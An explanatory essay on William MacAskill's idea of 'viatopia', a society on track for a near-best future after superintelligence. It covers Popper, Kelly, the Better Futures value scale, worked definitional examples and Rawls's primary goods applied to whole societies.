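# Viatopia: aiming for a society well placed to find a good future

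## Choosing a direction without knowing the best future

Viatopia is the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a society that has not yet reached a near-best future but is on course for one, whatever such a future turns out to be. The word means roughly "by way of this place". A viatopia is a waystation, valued for where it lets people go next. MacAskill wants societies to aim for one during the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every cognitive domain. He makes the case in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works.

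Many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, and MacAskill expects a change comparable to the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. Yet he finds that almost nobody has described a good society after that change, with some partial exceptions. Heads of AI companies have listed benefits such as cured diseases and material abundance, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has done so at the greatest length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about how life could keep its meaning when survival and work no longer take effort. Eric Drexler, an engineer, has argued that with enough abundance nearly everyone gains more from cooperating than from fighting over shares. MacAskill objects that the companies' lists describe a richer and healthier version of today's world, which he considers a poor guess at what the technology will bring. He argues that without a direction, people will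 get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce.

MacAskill thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so he rejects the obvious plan of describing a good society and building it. But he thinks they can still recognise a good position to be in. A teenager with no career in mind can tell that an education will keep careers open, and lost hikers know to climb to where they can see. Viatopia has to improve on two older approaches to reform.

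### Blueprints and repairs

Utopianism means working out an ideal end-state for society and aiming straight for it. Its best-known critic is the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) first states the utopian's reasoning fairly. On this view, rational action needs an aim, and someone who hasn't settled the final aim can't check whether the intermediate steps lead towards it. A rational reformer therefore needs at least a rough blueprint of the ideal state before taking any practical action. Popper considered this reasoning dangerous because it was convincing and attractive.

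Popper's objections are mostly about time and knowledge. Few people, or none, can judge a blueprint for a whole society, because nobody has experience of changes that large. Rebuilding a society takes longer than the builders' working lives, and ideals change in the meantime, so the steps already taken may lead away from what their successors want. Rebuilding also causes hardship, and the people in charge have to ignore many complaints. In ignoring the unreasonable ones, they also lose the reasonable ones, which are their only means of finding out whether the plan is working. And since no rational method exists for settling ultimate aims, Popper thought that planners who disagreed about them would end up using force.

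MacAskill adds that, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have described ideal societies that now look dystopian, though each generation was confident in its own. He sees no reason why a utopia designed today would fare better. Popper's treatment of Plato is the contested part of his book. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, classicists accused him of reading Plato ahistorically, relying on tendentious translations and missing the irony in the dialogues, and they did expose errors. The objection to blueprints doesn't depend on whether Popper read Plato correctly. Popper also didn't object to ambition itself, and he pointed out that institutions for keeping civil peace had once seemed unrealisable too.

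Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", which means finding and fighting "the greatest and most urgent evils of society". People agree more easily about evils than about ideals, because those who suffer can say so and others can hardly deny it. The reformer changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or a system of arbitration courts. If the change goes wrong, it does little damage and people can adjust it. Popper also hoped that politicians might start looking for their own mistakes.

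The futurist Kevin Kelly reached a similar position by thinking about technology. In *The Technium*, Kelly (2014) called himself "a protopian, not a utopian". He thinks new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve, but each also gives people a choice they did not have before, and that extra choice makes the overall effect slightly positive. He later described protopia more fully as a world one or two per cent better than last year's, "more a direction than a destination". Such gains compound, so one per cent a year multiplies the starting point about twentyfold over the three centuries he likes to look back on.

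In the Forethought essay, MacAskill grants that there is a lot to be said for protopianism. But he objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that protopianism, which solves problems one by one, gives no way to rank them. For example, it gives no way to decide whether societies should speed AI up to cure disease and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and use the time to improve wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. A protopian might choose the short-term gain and lose much more later.

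As stated, the objection is a little unfair to both Popper and Kelly. Popper did say to tackle the worst and most urgent evils first, and he allowed that the piecemeal reformer might keep a blueprint in mind. Kelly tells people to favour whatever expands their options, as science does and war doesn't, and wants institutions that guard against catastrophe. But neither rule seems to settle MacAskill's example. Disease is an urgent evil with victims who can testify to it, whereas the victims of a botched transition would mostly be people who don't exist yet. Kelly's rule doesn't clearly favour either side, since fast and slow AI development each open options that the other closes.

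A second difficulty, which looks more serious, is that both methods depend on correction. Popper's reforms are safe because they are small and adjustable. Kelly expects people to steer by using a technology, measuring its harms and inventing remedies, and he thinks it will take decades to understand what language models do well and badly. He says protopia works only if no catastrophe interrupts the compounding. If the transition takes years instead of decades, or if some early choice becomes very hard to reverse, there will be few chances to correct mistakes. A protopian who noticed this would want to protect the conditions under which correction works, and would then hold a position close to MacAskill's.

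A utopian can still ask how anybody can tell that a step leads towards the final aim if nobody knows what that aim is. MacAskill replies that some conditions help in reaching almost any future we might aim for. The importance of this reply depends on how hard good futures are to reach, so he needs a way to measure that difficulty.

### A scale for futures

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, measures futures against the best that humanity could realistically get. A highly intelligent and well-informed observer could rank all possible futures by value, weighting each by how likely it is from today. A *best feasible future* would be at the 99.99th percentile of that ranking, leaving a one in ten thousand chance of a better one. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great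 future* has at least 50%.

These percentages measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles between extinction, which is set at 0, and a best feasible future, which is set at 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Anything worse than extinction has a negative value. The method comes from standard expected utility theory and assumes, among other things, that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is a very substantive assumption, and it conflicts with some reasonable moral views.

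Under this definition, if a wonderful future is less than half as good as the best one, then a coin flip between the best future and extinction is better than getting the wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that a person could believe the gamble has more value and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

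On this scale, an "outcome" is the whole history of a society. Suppose a dictator seizes power and then uses it benevolently. Someone who thinks a future reached this way could never be near-best can rate it lower on the scale, because the seizure of power is part of what they are evaluating.

### Why the target may be narrow

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great. They first point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid hierarchies based on birth. Prevailing moral beliefs sustained these practices more than scarcity did, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

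The authors think the present is also a moral catastrophe. Their main example is farming, which subjects tens of billions of animals a year to lives of misery. This suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They add that people with many other moral outlooks reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A religious believer may see a world that mostly follows the wrong faith, an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist sees extreme inequality and alienated workers. These views can't all be right, but almost any moral outlook implies that societies commonly lose much of their value through something most of their members accept.

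Even a rich and peaceful society could make serious moral errors that its inhabitants might never notice. "No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with war gone and nature restored. Many people would call that close to ideal. But if the society also includes vast numbers of digital minds, it has to decide how to treat them. If humans own them as property, they may fare far worse than they could have. If they get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber everybody else and take control of society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. Disagreement about wellbeing raises a similar problem. A future full of machines in constant bliss is superb if only conscious experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also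 needs friendship, knowledge and autonomy. On questions like these, there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would accept.

How could a single error cost so much? The authors suggest that value may behave like a product of factors. Take six features of a future, each scored between 0 and 1:

0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87

The product of the six scores is 0.021, even though their average of 0.78 sounds like a good future. Raising the one bad score from 0.03 to 0.95 increases the product to 0.67. That still isn't near-best, since six equal factors would each have to be above 0.98 to multiply to 0.9.

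They also run the model with five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034. One at the 99.9th percentile, slightly below their threshold for the best feasible future, scores about 0.48. Measured against that score, only around 1.5% of the random futures would count as mostly great.

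The model's result that good futures are rare depends mostly on two assumptions: that the scores for each area should be multiplied, and that they are independent. Someone who thinks that strengths in one area make up for failures in another should add the scores instead, and the first example then counts as a good future. The scores may not be independent either, since a society wise enough to get digital minds right might well get population ethics right too. If the scores rise and fall together, good futures are less rare than the model implies.

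The model also leaves out futures with negative value. It multiplies positive numbers, so the worst future it can represent is worth almost nothing. But a civilisation might spread suffering wildlife to other planets or run enormous numbers of miserable digital minds. A bigger and more capable civilisation would then do more harm, whereas in the model a higher score on any factor always helps. MacAskill says that the series concentrates on improving good futures, though he takes the risk of astronomical suffering seriously. His draft estimate gives bads such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. He expects people to create bads less often than they pass up goods, and he suspects that pursuing the upside generally matters more, though he says he is far from certain. This is a judgement about likelihoods, and the product model provides no evidence for it.

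In a more general argument, the authors sort moral views by how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources in the same use give twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Spreading further wouldn't be enough if, as the authors think likely, the very best uses of matter and energy are far better than merely good ones. Most resources would then have to go to almost exactly the best use.

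Many people will find that fanatical and prefer a bounded view, on which value levels off. The authors argue that this helps less than it seems to. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's part is so small that value is nearly linear over that range, so the bounded view gives much the same result as the linear one. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends heavily on how bad things are counted. Suppose the view totals goods and bads separately, and one solar system of common-sense utopia is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. Then in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, one star system's worth of bads is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. If the view subtracts bads from goods first, small amounts of bads matter less. But it also implies that a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced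 by goods, would become mostly great if one happy solar system were added.

Easygoing views exist, but the authors find them few and awkward. The argument from galaxies won't persuade a reader who doubts that value works this way. The argument from unnoticed moral error needs far fewer assumptions and seems stronger.

People can still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them.

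### Surviving and flourishing

If good futures are rare even among those in which humanity survives, then avoiding disaster is not enough to secure one. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay, expresses the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value from extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

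Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving survival at 80% but making the surviving future the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

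These inputs are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views, and the ratio is very sensitive to them:

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from ensuring survival | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Flourishing has the larger scale exactly when its percentage is lower than survival's, so the comparison can also favor survival. If the chance of survival were 80% and the expected value of the surviving future were 90%, ensuring survival would add 18 percentage points of expected value, while perfecting the future would add only 8. If the surviving future had an expected value of minus 10%, ensuring survival would lower expected value by 2 points. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the 10% figure for flourishing,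 so MacAskill's case depends heavily on the argument for a narrow target.

MacAskill thinks flourishing is also the more neglected problem, since most people have strong selfish reasons to avoid catastrophe but few to care whether a pleasant future falls far short of a better one. But the 72% is the value of solving the problem completely, and nobody knows how to do that. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he claims only that flourishing and survival are roughly similar priorities. Any part of that gain has to come from what people can do now, while they still don't know what the best future is.

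## What viatopia means and how demanding the definition is

MacAskill's wording has shifted each time he has explained viatopia. In August 2025, at the end of his introduction to the *Better Futures* essays, he called it a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they may be. He guessed that in such a state the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe would be very low, many moral points of view could flourish, many futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. He thought getting closer to viatopia was the world's key priority, but he didn't develop the idea in the rest of the series.

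That October, Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, a competition essay about how to win support for the idea, described viatopia as "an intermediate societal state helping humanity converge toward optimal futures". MacAskill's own short definition, from January 2026, is "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". It appears in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the website version of his essay on post-superintelligence society. He presents viatopia as a more general form of the long reflection, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. The long reflection would be a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. It would be one kind of viatopia, but MacAskill doesn't want the concept to require a long period, because superintelligence could do so much of the thinking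 that the reflection takes little calendar time.

In an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026, MacAskill kept the phrase "on track" and the 90% threshold for a near-best future. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked for the key properties of a viatopia, MacAskill mostly answered with questions. He asked how widely people should share power, who should hold it (one society, all humans, AIs or future generations), when the biggest decisions should happen, and whether people should settle them by voting, by markets or in some other way. He said these questions mattered more than his current answers, which change a lot. The January essay was supposed to open a series on what a viatopia would look like in practice. According to Forethought's list of his articles, his publications from February to April were about AI character, moral public goods, practical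 projects and population ethics.

The difference between the August and January wordings matters because a society that *can* guide itself to a near-best future may not do so. In the interview, MacAskill said this is the most likely way for moral reflection to fail. People hear the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity, agree that they work, and then change nothing. A society of such people might have every ability it needed and still not be on track. The January essay mixes the two ideas. It ends by describing a society with the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer itself, but its precise definition, in a footnote, depends only on where a society is likely to end up.

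His two analogies illustrate different advantages of a waystation. Education helps the teenager in most of the careers she might later pick, and climbing helps the lost hikers find out where to go. In the interview he gave the hikers two other options, which match the older approaches to reform. They could guess at the right path and follow it, as a utopian would, or deal with immediate problems such as low supplies, as a protopian would.

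Both analogies make the task look easier than it is. Lost hikers will usually recognise the way home when they see it, but people with a clear view of every possible future might still disagree about which one is good. An education changes what the teenager wants, so it isn't a neutral tool. Wiblin suggested a third comparison, which MacAskill liked, to the founders of a new country. They may disagree about its laws but find it easier to agree on a constitutional convention and a way of voting. This comparison at least includes people who disagree.

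### The precise definition

In the footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1, the calculation is short. List the futures the society might have, multiply the value of each (*v*) by its probability (*p*), and add up the results. The society is a viatopia if

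*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … ≥ 0.5

The two percentages in MacAskill's account are easy to confuse. The 90% threshold determines whether a single future counts as near-best, while the 50% threshold applies to the average value of the different futures a society might have.

Each probability is how confident a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would be in that future, whatever the citizens themselves believe. A society could therefore be a viatopia without anyone in it knowing, or not be one even though all its members felt sure they were on course. The best feasible outcome is also fixed from today's standpoint, so if people in 2150 had already thrown away most of what was once possible, they couldn't qualify by making excellent use of what was left.

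This is a very high standard. With the illustrative figures from *Better Futures*, the world today has an expected value of 0.08 and would need about six times that to qualify. If the chance of survival stayed at 80%, the surviving futures would have to average 0.625. That is better than "mostly great", and MacAskill and Moorhouse think mostly-great futures are rare.

The definition is lenient in one respect, though, because it doesn't require existential risk to be low. A society with a 45% chance of extinction would qualify if its other futures averaged slightly more than 0.91 in value.

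The cut-off at one half is a convention. In *Better Futures*, which uses the same cut-off for a mostly-great future, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that there is "nothing magical" about it, since moving from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as moving from 45% to 55%. Likewise, a reform that took a society from 0.08 to 0.30 would do more good than one that took it from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second would produce a viatopia.

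### Versions for other moral views

Some people think futures can be better or worse but deny that one can be 60% as good as another. For them, MacAskill drops expected value from the definition and describes a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of leading to a near-best outcome and a very low probability of leading to an astronomically bad one. "Near-best" then has to mean something like "nearly as good as a best feasible future", because it can't be defined as a percentage such as 90%.

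Other people reject impartial value, the idea that a whole future can be good or bad from no particular person's point of view. MacAskill suggests that they compare the expected *choiceworthiness* of different states of society, meaning how strong the reasons are for choosing each one. Those reasons can include duties and rights as well as results.

He describes these as "minor departures" from the main definition, which seems a little optimistic. Calculating an expectation requires numbers, so the choiceworthiness version doesn't help someone who rejects both impartial value and numerical value. Another difficulty is that, on some views, some futures are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. Someone with such a view can't put all futures in one ranking, so there is no 99.99th percentile to serve as the best feasible future.

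In *Better Futures*, MacAskill concedes that his project may hold little interest for someone with no conception of good outcomes. But he suspects that even they will need a substitute for one to explain why it would be worse for a trillion people to be tortured than for a billion to be mildly unhappy.

### Three invented societies

Three made-up cases show how the main definition behaves, and how its verdicts compare with those of the version based on probabilities.

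| Society | Possible futures | Expected value | Main definition | Probability version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% chance of 0.95, 40% chance of 0 | 0.57 | Passes | Fails |
| B | 0.55 for certain | 0.55 | Passes | Fails |
| C | 90% chance of 0.95, 10% chance of −5 | 0.355 | Fails | Fails |

Society A is a viatopia by the main definition, although it has a 40% chance of ending in extinction. It ranks slightly above Society B, which is completely safe. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this kind of comparison, but few passengers would say that a plane with a 40% chance of crashing was on track for its destination. A 60% chance isn't very high, so Society A doesn't meet the probability version of the definition.

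Society B fits the ordinary phrase even less well, since it has no chance of a near-best future. It also need not be a waystation. If its founders permanently fixed every important institution and the result was a pleasant society worth 0.55, it would still meet the main definition, even though nothing would come after it. MacAskill's short definition includes the word "intermediate", but nothing in the calculation corresponds to it.

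A reader of the essay raised the opposite possibility, a society that never settles on a final answer and stays open to improvement forever. The calculation allows for this too, because an outcome is a society's whole history, and a history of endless revision could be near-best.

Society C has the best claim to be "on track", because it will probably get there, but it fails because of its 10% chance of a bad outcome. It would pass if that outcome scored no worse than −3.55, so the result depends on how heavily suffering is weighted. MacAskill's draft estimate is that suffering should get 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. If the bad future contains as much suffering as the best feasible one contains happiness, it scores between −4 and −10 with his weights, and C fails throughout that range. With equal weights it scores −1, C's expected value rises to 0.755, and C passes easily.

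The three societies therefore rank C, A, B by the ordinary meaning of "on track for a near-best future", and A, B, C by expected value. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring the definition closer to the phrase, and all three societies would fail. But that standard would be extremely hard to meet, since even a society whose surviving futures were all perfect would fail if its chance of extinction exceeded 10%.

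The probability version can be more lenient than a test of expected value, even though all three societies fail it. Take a society with a 99% chance of a future worth 0.95 and a 1% chance of one worth −100. If 1% counts as very low, the society passes the probability version, yet its expected value is about −0.06, slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill doesn't say what "very high" and "very low" mean. On a view where we can't measure how much worse one catastrophe is than another, it's hard to see how he could set a lower permitted probability for worse catastrophes.

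The expected-value version seems more useful for comparing real policies, because it accounts for both the likelihood and the size of a disaster. "On track for a near-best future" is a convenient summary of that version, but people who know only the phrase will misjudge cases like B and C.

### The definition and the list of features

MacAskill defines viatopia by what it achieves, without specifying how. In the January essay, he lists features that might help, such as abundance, low catastrophic risk, open options and good collective reasoning, and calls the list a provisional illustration of what viatopia might look like. Each item is a hypothesis that the feature raises the expected value of the future, and any of these hypotheses could be false without affecting the definition.

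The definition of viatopia doesn't require moral pluralism. A society with a single official morality would qualify if its expected value were high enough, though in August 2025 MacAskill thought that many moral points of view would plausibly flourish in a viatopia.

The definition rules out a benevolent autocracy only for someone who thinks that a future reached in that way loses most of its value. MacAskill thinks such an autocracy is unlikely to do well enough, and he gave three reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview. Any single ruler probably has the wrong moral outlook and would keep it even after reflection. People who rise to supreme power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, are often far worse than average. Rulers are also less likely to reflect well, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. These are predictions about how autocracies turn out, so someone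 who predicted otherwise could accept his definition and favour an autocracy. He said that many people who worry about existential risk do want power concentrated, so that a few actors can prevent disaster, and that this view isn't insane.

Simon, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Forethought essay, proposed something quite different, suggesting that markets might be the best route to viatopia. He argued that if governments prevent any single superintelligence from dominating and tax activities that harm third parties, people trading freely could discover a good future without anybody designing it. He cited theorems in welfare economics as showing that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replied that the theorems prove less than this. The first shows only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a world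 with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. The second shows that markets can reach the best outcome after a suitable transfer of wealth, but the transfer may account for most of the benefit. Simon agreed that redistribution was important. They could disagree about which institutions produce good futures without questioning what a viatopia is.

MacAskill also leaves it unclear whether his well-informed observer knows which moral view is correct. Suppose the builders of a superintelligence make it a classical utilitarian, aiming only to maximize total happiness, and put it in charge of everything. MacAskill told Wiblin that this seems very bad from a viatopian perspective. But if classical utilitarianism is true, the plan works, and the observer knows both facts, the resulting society has an excellent expected value and is a viatopia. If the observer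 is as unsure about morality as people are today, the society's value under classical utilitarianism counts only in proportion to the chance that the theory is true, and the rest of its expected value depends on how good its future would be under other theories. MacAskill's verdict makes more sense with an uncertain observer, though it is reasonable practical advice in either case, because whoever has to decide will be uncertain.

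### Whether the idea is empty

Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the notion was slightly vacuous, since it might just be obvious that people who want a really good future should first get to a position from which one is likely. MacAskill partly agreed. He said that viatopia isn't "the most substantive thing" and is deliberately a framework for organising people's thinking. But he thought it wasn't trivial, because both utopians and their critics have believed things that conflict with it.

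On its own, the definition seems nearly empty as advice. Chess players could define a strong position as one from which they are likely to win, but a beginner would learn nothing from that and would need rules of thumb, such as keeping the king safe. In MacAskill's proposal, the practical guidance has to come from the list of features. He seems to agree, since he recommends a "sufficiently-specified conception" of viatopia as a guide. In his forum comment, Simon asked for examples where a protopian and a viatopian would act differently, given that a protopian would probably want most of the items on the list too. Looking for such examples is a better test than asking whether the definition is interesting.

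Still, the definition affects priorities. It counts the value of the whole future, so an irreversible mistake is far worse than a delay of a few years, even a delay to something as valuable as curing diseases. MacAskill gave Wiblin this ordering as an example of what viatopians would do differently. The definition has substance, because a person could reasonably reject this ordering, for instance if they think that people who are ill now have a stronger claim.

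The concept's usefulness also depends on the disputed premise that a near-best future is hard to reach. MacAskill said that if reaching one only takes removing the obvious evils, such as poverty, ill health and dictatorship, and letting technology advance, then viatopia isn't very interesting, because society will probably reach it anyway.

### Whether anyone can describe a viatopia

David Mathers, another commenter on the Forethought essay, raised a harder problem. If people are bad at working out what utopia would look like, they may be just as bad, or worse, at working out what viatopia would look like. In that case, switching from utopian to viatopian planning would be useless or harmful.

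Taken literally, MacAskill's definition makes this problem worse. To check whether a society reaches 0.5, somebody has to know how good each of its possible futures is and how likely each one is. Utopians kept getting the first question wrong, and only the ideal observer, not anyone alive, can answer both.

People have sometimes chosen intermediate stages badly. Many Marxists expected the dictatorship of the proletariat to be a temporary step towards a classless society, but the states that revolutionaries built in its name remained dictatorships for decades. Those revolutionaries were wrong about what their intermediate stage would lead to, and viatopians have to make the same kind of prediction. This is true even if, as a viatopian could argue, the failure counts against utopianism because the revolutionaries had a fixed destination in mind.

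A better reply is that people only need to judge whether a change would improve a society's prospects, not calculate the total. Sometimes they can judge this without knowing which future to aim for. If two societies differ only in their risk of nuclear war, almost anybody who expects the future to be good on balance will prefer the safer one, whatever they think an ideal society is. The teenager analogy relies on judgements like this.

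However, parents recommend education partly because they have seen how earlier teenagers turned out with and without it. Nobody has watched a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence, so people have to support the features of a viatopia with reasoning and loose historical parallels. This reply to Mathers therefore works well for avoiding nuclear war, but less well for features whose long-run effects are in dispute.

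Mathers also noticed that the January essay didn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, which seems like something to avoid on the way to a good future. MacAskill had named reducing the concentration of power as a promising area of work in August 2025, and in April 2026 he told Wiblin that he was "very pro distribution of power". The list was only an illustration, but the omission is mild evidence for Mathers's worry, since MacAskill invented the concept and still left out a feature he cares about a great deal. Informed people also disagree about this feature. It is easier to start with things that almost any society would want more of.

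## Goods that help a society whatever it aims at

MacAskill begins his list with what he calls *societal primary goods*, things that would benefit a society whatever futures its members are aiming for. In the Forethought essay he suggests five: abundant material goods, advanced science and technology, enough coordination to prevent wars and other "negative-sum" contests (those that leave the competitors worse off overall), the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He doesn't argue for each good separately. He gets the idea by analogy with the "primary goods" of the political philosopher John Rawls, so his case depends heavily on how well the analogy works.

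### Choosing without knowing your own aims

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles of justice people would agree to if nobody could tilt them in their own favour. He imagines people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about psychology and society but not their own class, talents or generation. Each has a plan for life but doesn't know whether it centres on prayer, money or raising children.

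Rawls thinks people behind the veil of ignorance can choose principles without knowing their own aims, because they can rely on primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. Some are natural, such as health and intelligence, and society controls these only indirectly. The social ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. People behind the veil can work out that more of these will probably help, whatever their plans turn out to be. Rawls grants that some people may discover, perhaps for religious reasons, that they didn't want more. He thinks it was still rational for them to ask for a larger share, because nobody will force them to take it.

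Rawls also uses primary goods to compare how well off people are. His "difference principle" allows inequalities in income and authority only if they improve the prospects of the worst-off group. He identifies that group by comparing people's shares of primary goods, not how much satisfaction they get from using them. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over the other primary goods, so except in extenuating circumstances a society can't take away political rights in return for higher incomes.

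### The objection that primary goods favour some ways of life

Two philosophers soon argued that these goods are less all-purpose than they look. Adrian Piper summarises both arguments in the chapter *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), pointed out that people who prefer more wealth to less will set up a society built on that preference. When the veil is lifted, one of them may discover that she is a socialist and finds that society unacceptable. Thomas Nagel, in "Rawls on Justice" (1973), argued more generally that primary goods favour more individualistic ideas of a good life over those that depend on how the people in a society relate to one another. People behind the veil may therefore commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

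Rawls's remark about declining a larger share doesn't resolve this, because even if the socialist gives her money away, she will still live among people who kept theirs.

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He distinguished having some control over resources, which almost any way of life needs, from wanting to be rich. A religious order needs land and buildings even if its members own nothing. He claimed only that each way of life would have a fair chance to attract followers in a just society, not that all would do equally well. If a way of life couldn't survive under equal freedom and mutual toleration, he thought people should question whether it was viable and whether its passing was a loss. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, defended liberal theories similarly. He argued that socialists who can't convince others to join them will struggle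 to get the resources for a socialist community, but that this results from other people's free judgements and doesn't show that the liberal scheme is biased.

In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, János Kis (2002) thinks these defences fail. He concentrates on self-respect, which Rawls called perhaps the most important primary good. For Rawls, people get a secure sense of their own worth from equal rights and from associations they freely join. A communalist may reply that proper self-respect comes from belonging to the community one was born into. The dispute is about which kind of self-respect is appropriate, not which arrangement makes people feel better, so nobody can decide whether the individualist or the communalist bears the heavier burden without first deciding which of them is right.

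In a preface written in 1990, Rawls called his original account of primary goods a "serious weakness", because it left unclear whether the goods rested on facts about human psychology or on a moral ideal of the person. He chose the ideal, and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, whatever they happen to prefer. Such citizens can act on a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. This makes the list easier to defend, but it no longer relies on the claim that everybody wants these things. Kis thinks the later theory as a whole also has a major drawback, since Rawls addresses it to citizens who already live in a constitutional democracy and can't use it to show that democracy is better than its rivals.

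### From one person to a whole society

MacAskill's version replaces the person behind the veil with a society that doesn't know which future is best. In one way this suits the argument better, because MacAskill thinks the society's ignorance is real and may last a long time. Rawls's veil is imaginary, and the people behind it already have aims that they will learn when it lifts.

Considering a whole society rather than an individual also strengthens one defence of primary goods. Allen Buchanan argued in 1975 that rational people know their values might be mistaken, so they should want flexible resources in case they change their minds. Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who gives away everything he earns beyond bare subsistence because the world contains so much misery. The ascetic can admit that he may become a hedonist one day, but if he saves money for that day, he fails to live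 by what he now believes. This seems a good reply for an individual. It's weaker when a whole generation of ascetics has to decide what to leave to its descendants, who will have convictions of their own and didn't choose poverty.

Other parts of the objection are stronger when applied to societies. Rawls could set aside people who want less because they can turn down the extra, but individuals mostly can't turn down features of a whole society. A monk who refuses a pay rise still has to live in a world with engineered viruses or a global market. Nagel's complaint also applies more directly, because technology and trade change the relationships that some people's ideals depend on.

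A society's aim is also hard to define. A person with conflicting desires can usually weigh them and settle on a plan, but a society may contain one group that wants to convert everybody, another that wants to be left alone, and two more that want the same holy city. One of Rawls's central complaints against utilitarianism was that it extends the rules of choice for one person to society as a whole. But if a good has to help every member, almost nothing qualifies. Rawls noticed this too, saying that if people knew their own circumstances and had to agree unanimously, they could decide "only a few rather obvious cases".

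He had a more usable standard for some policies, which he called the principle of the common interest. It ranks institutions by how well they secure the conditions everybody needs to pursue their aims, and his examples include public order, public health and defence in a just war. For MacAskill's purposes, a reasonable test might be whether people with very different aims could each expect to get further if everyone in the society, including their rivals, had more of the good. Doubling the budgets of both groups that want the holy city, for example, may only lead to a bigger war. This test is looser than "whatever futures people are aiming towards", but a society full of opposed aims probably can't meet a stricter one.

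### Material abundance

Money and materials are useful whether a society wants hospitals, monasteries, telescopes or nature reserves. Abundance can also give opposed groups less to fight over, as Drexler argues. It does less for people who want something that can't be multiplied, such as the highest rank or a particular piece of land, and it can undermine a community whose members are close because they depend on each other to get by.

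Rawls, who invented the idea of primary goods, held that individuals behind the veil of ignorance should want more wealth, but he thought a whole society could have enough. He says each generation must save until its successors can maintain just institutions and equal liberties, and after that justice requires no further net saving. He thinks people want meaningful work in free association with others, which doesn't take great wealth. Beyond some point, he says, wealth is more likely to get in the way, as "a meaningless distraction at best".

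Abundance can also pay for repression. A government with large oil revenues needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can afford both handouts and a big security service. Advanced AI could make this easier, since a ruler with automated police would need fewer people willing to follow orders. A society's total wealth doesn't show who controls it. Rawls's theory is about how to divide primary goods among people, a question that drops out when the goods are treated as belonging to society as a whole. In his 1990 preface he favours spreading the ownership of capital widely from the start, partly to stop a small group from controlling the economy and, through it, politics. Abundance seems to pass the test of helping a society whatever its aims only if something like this is in place.

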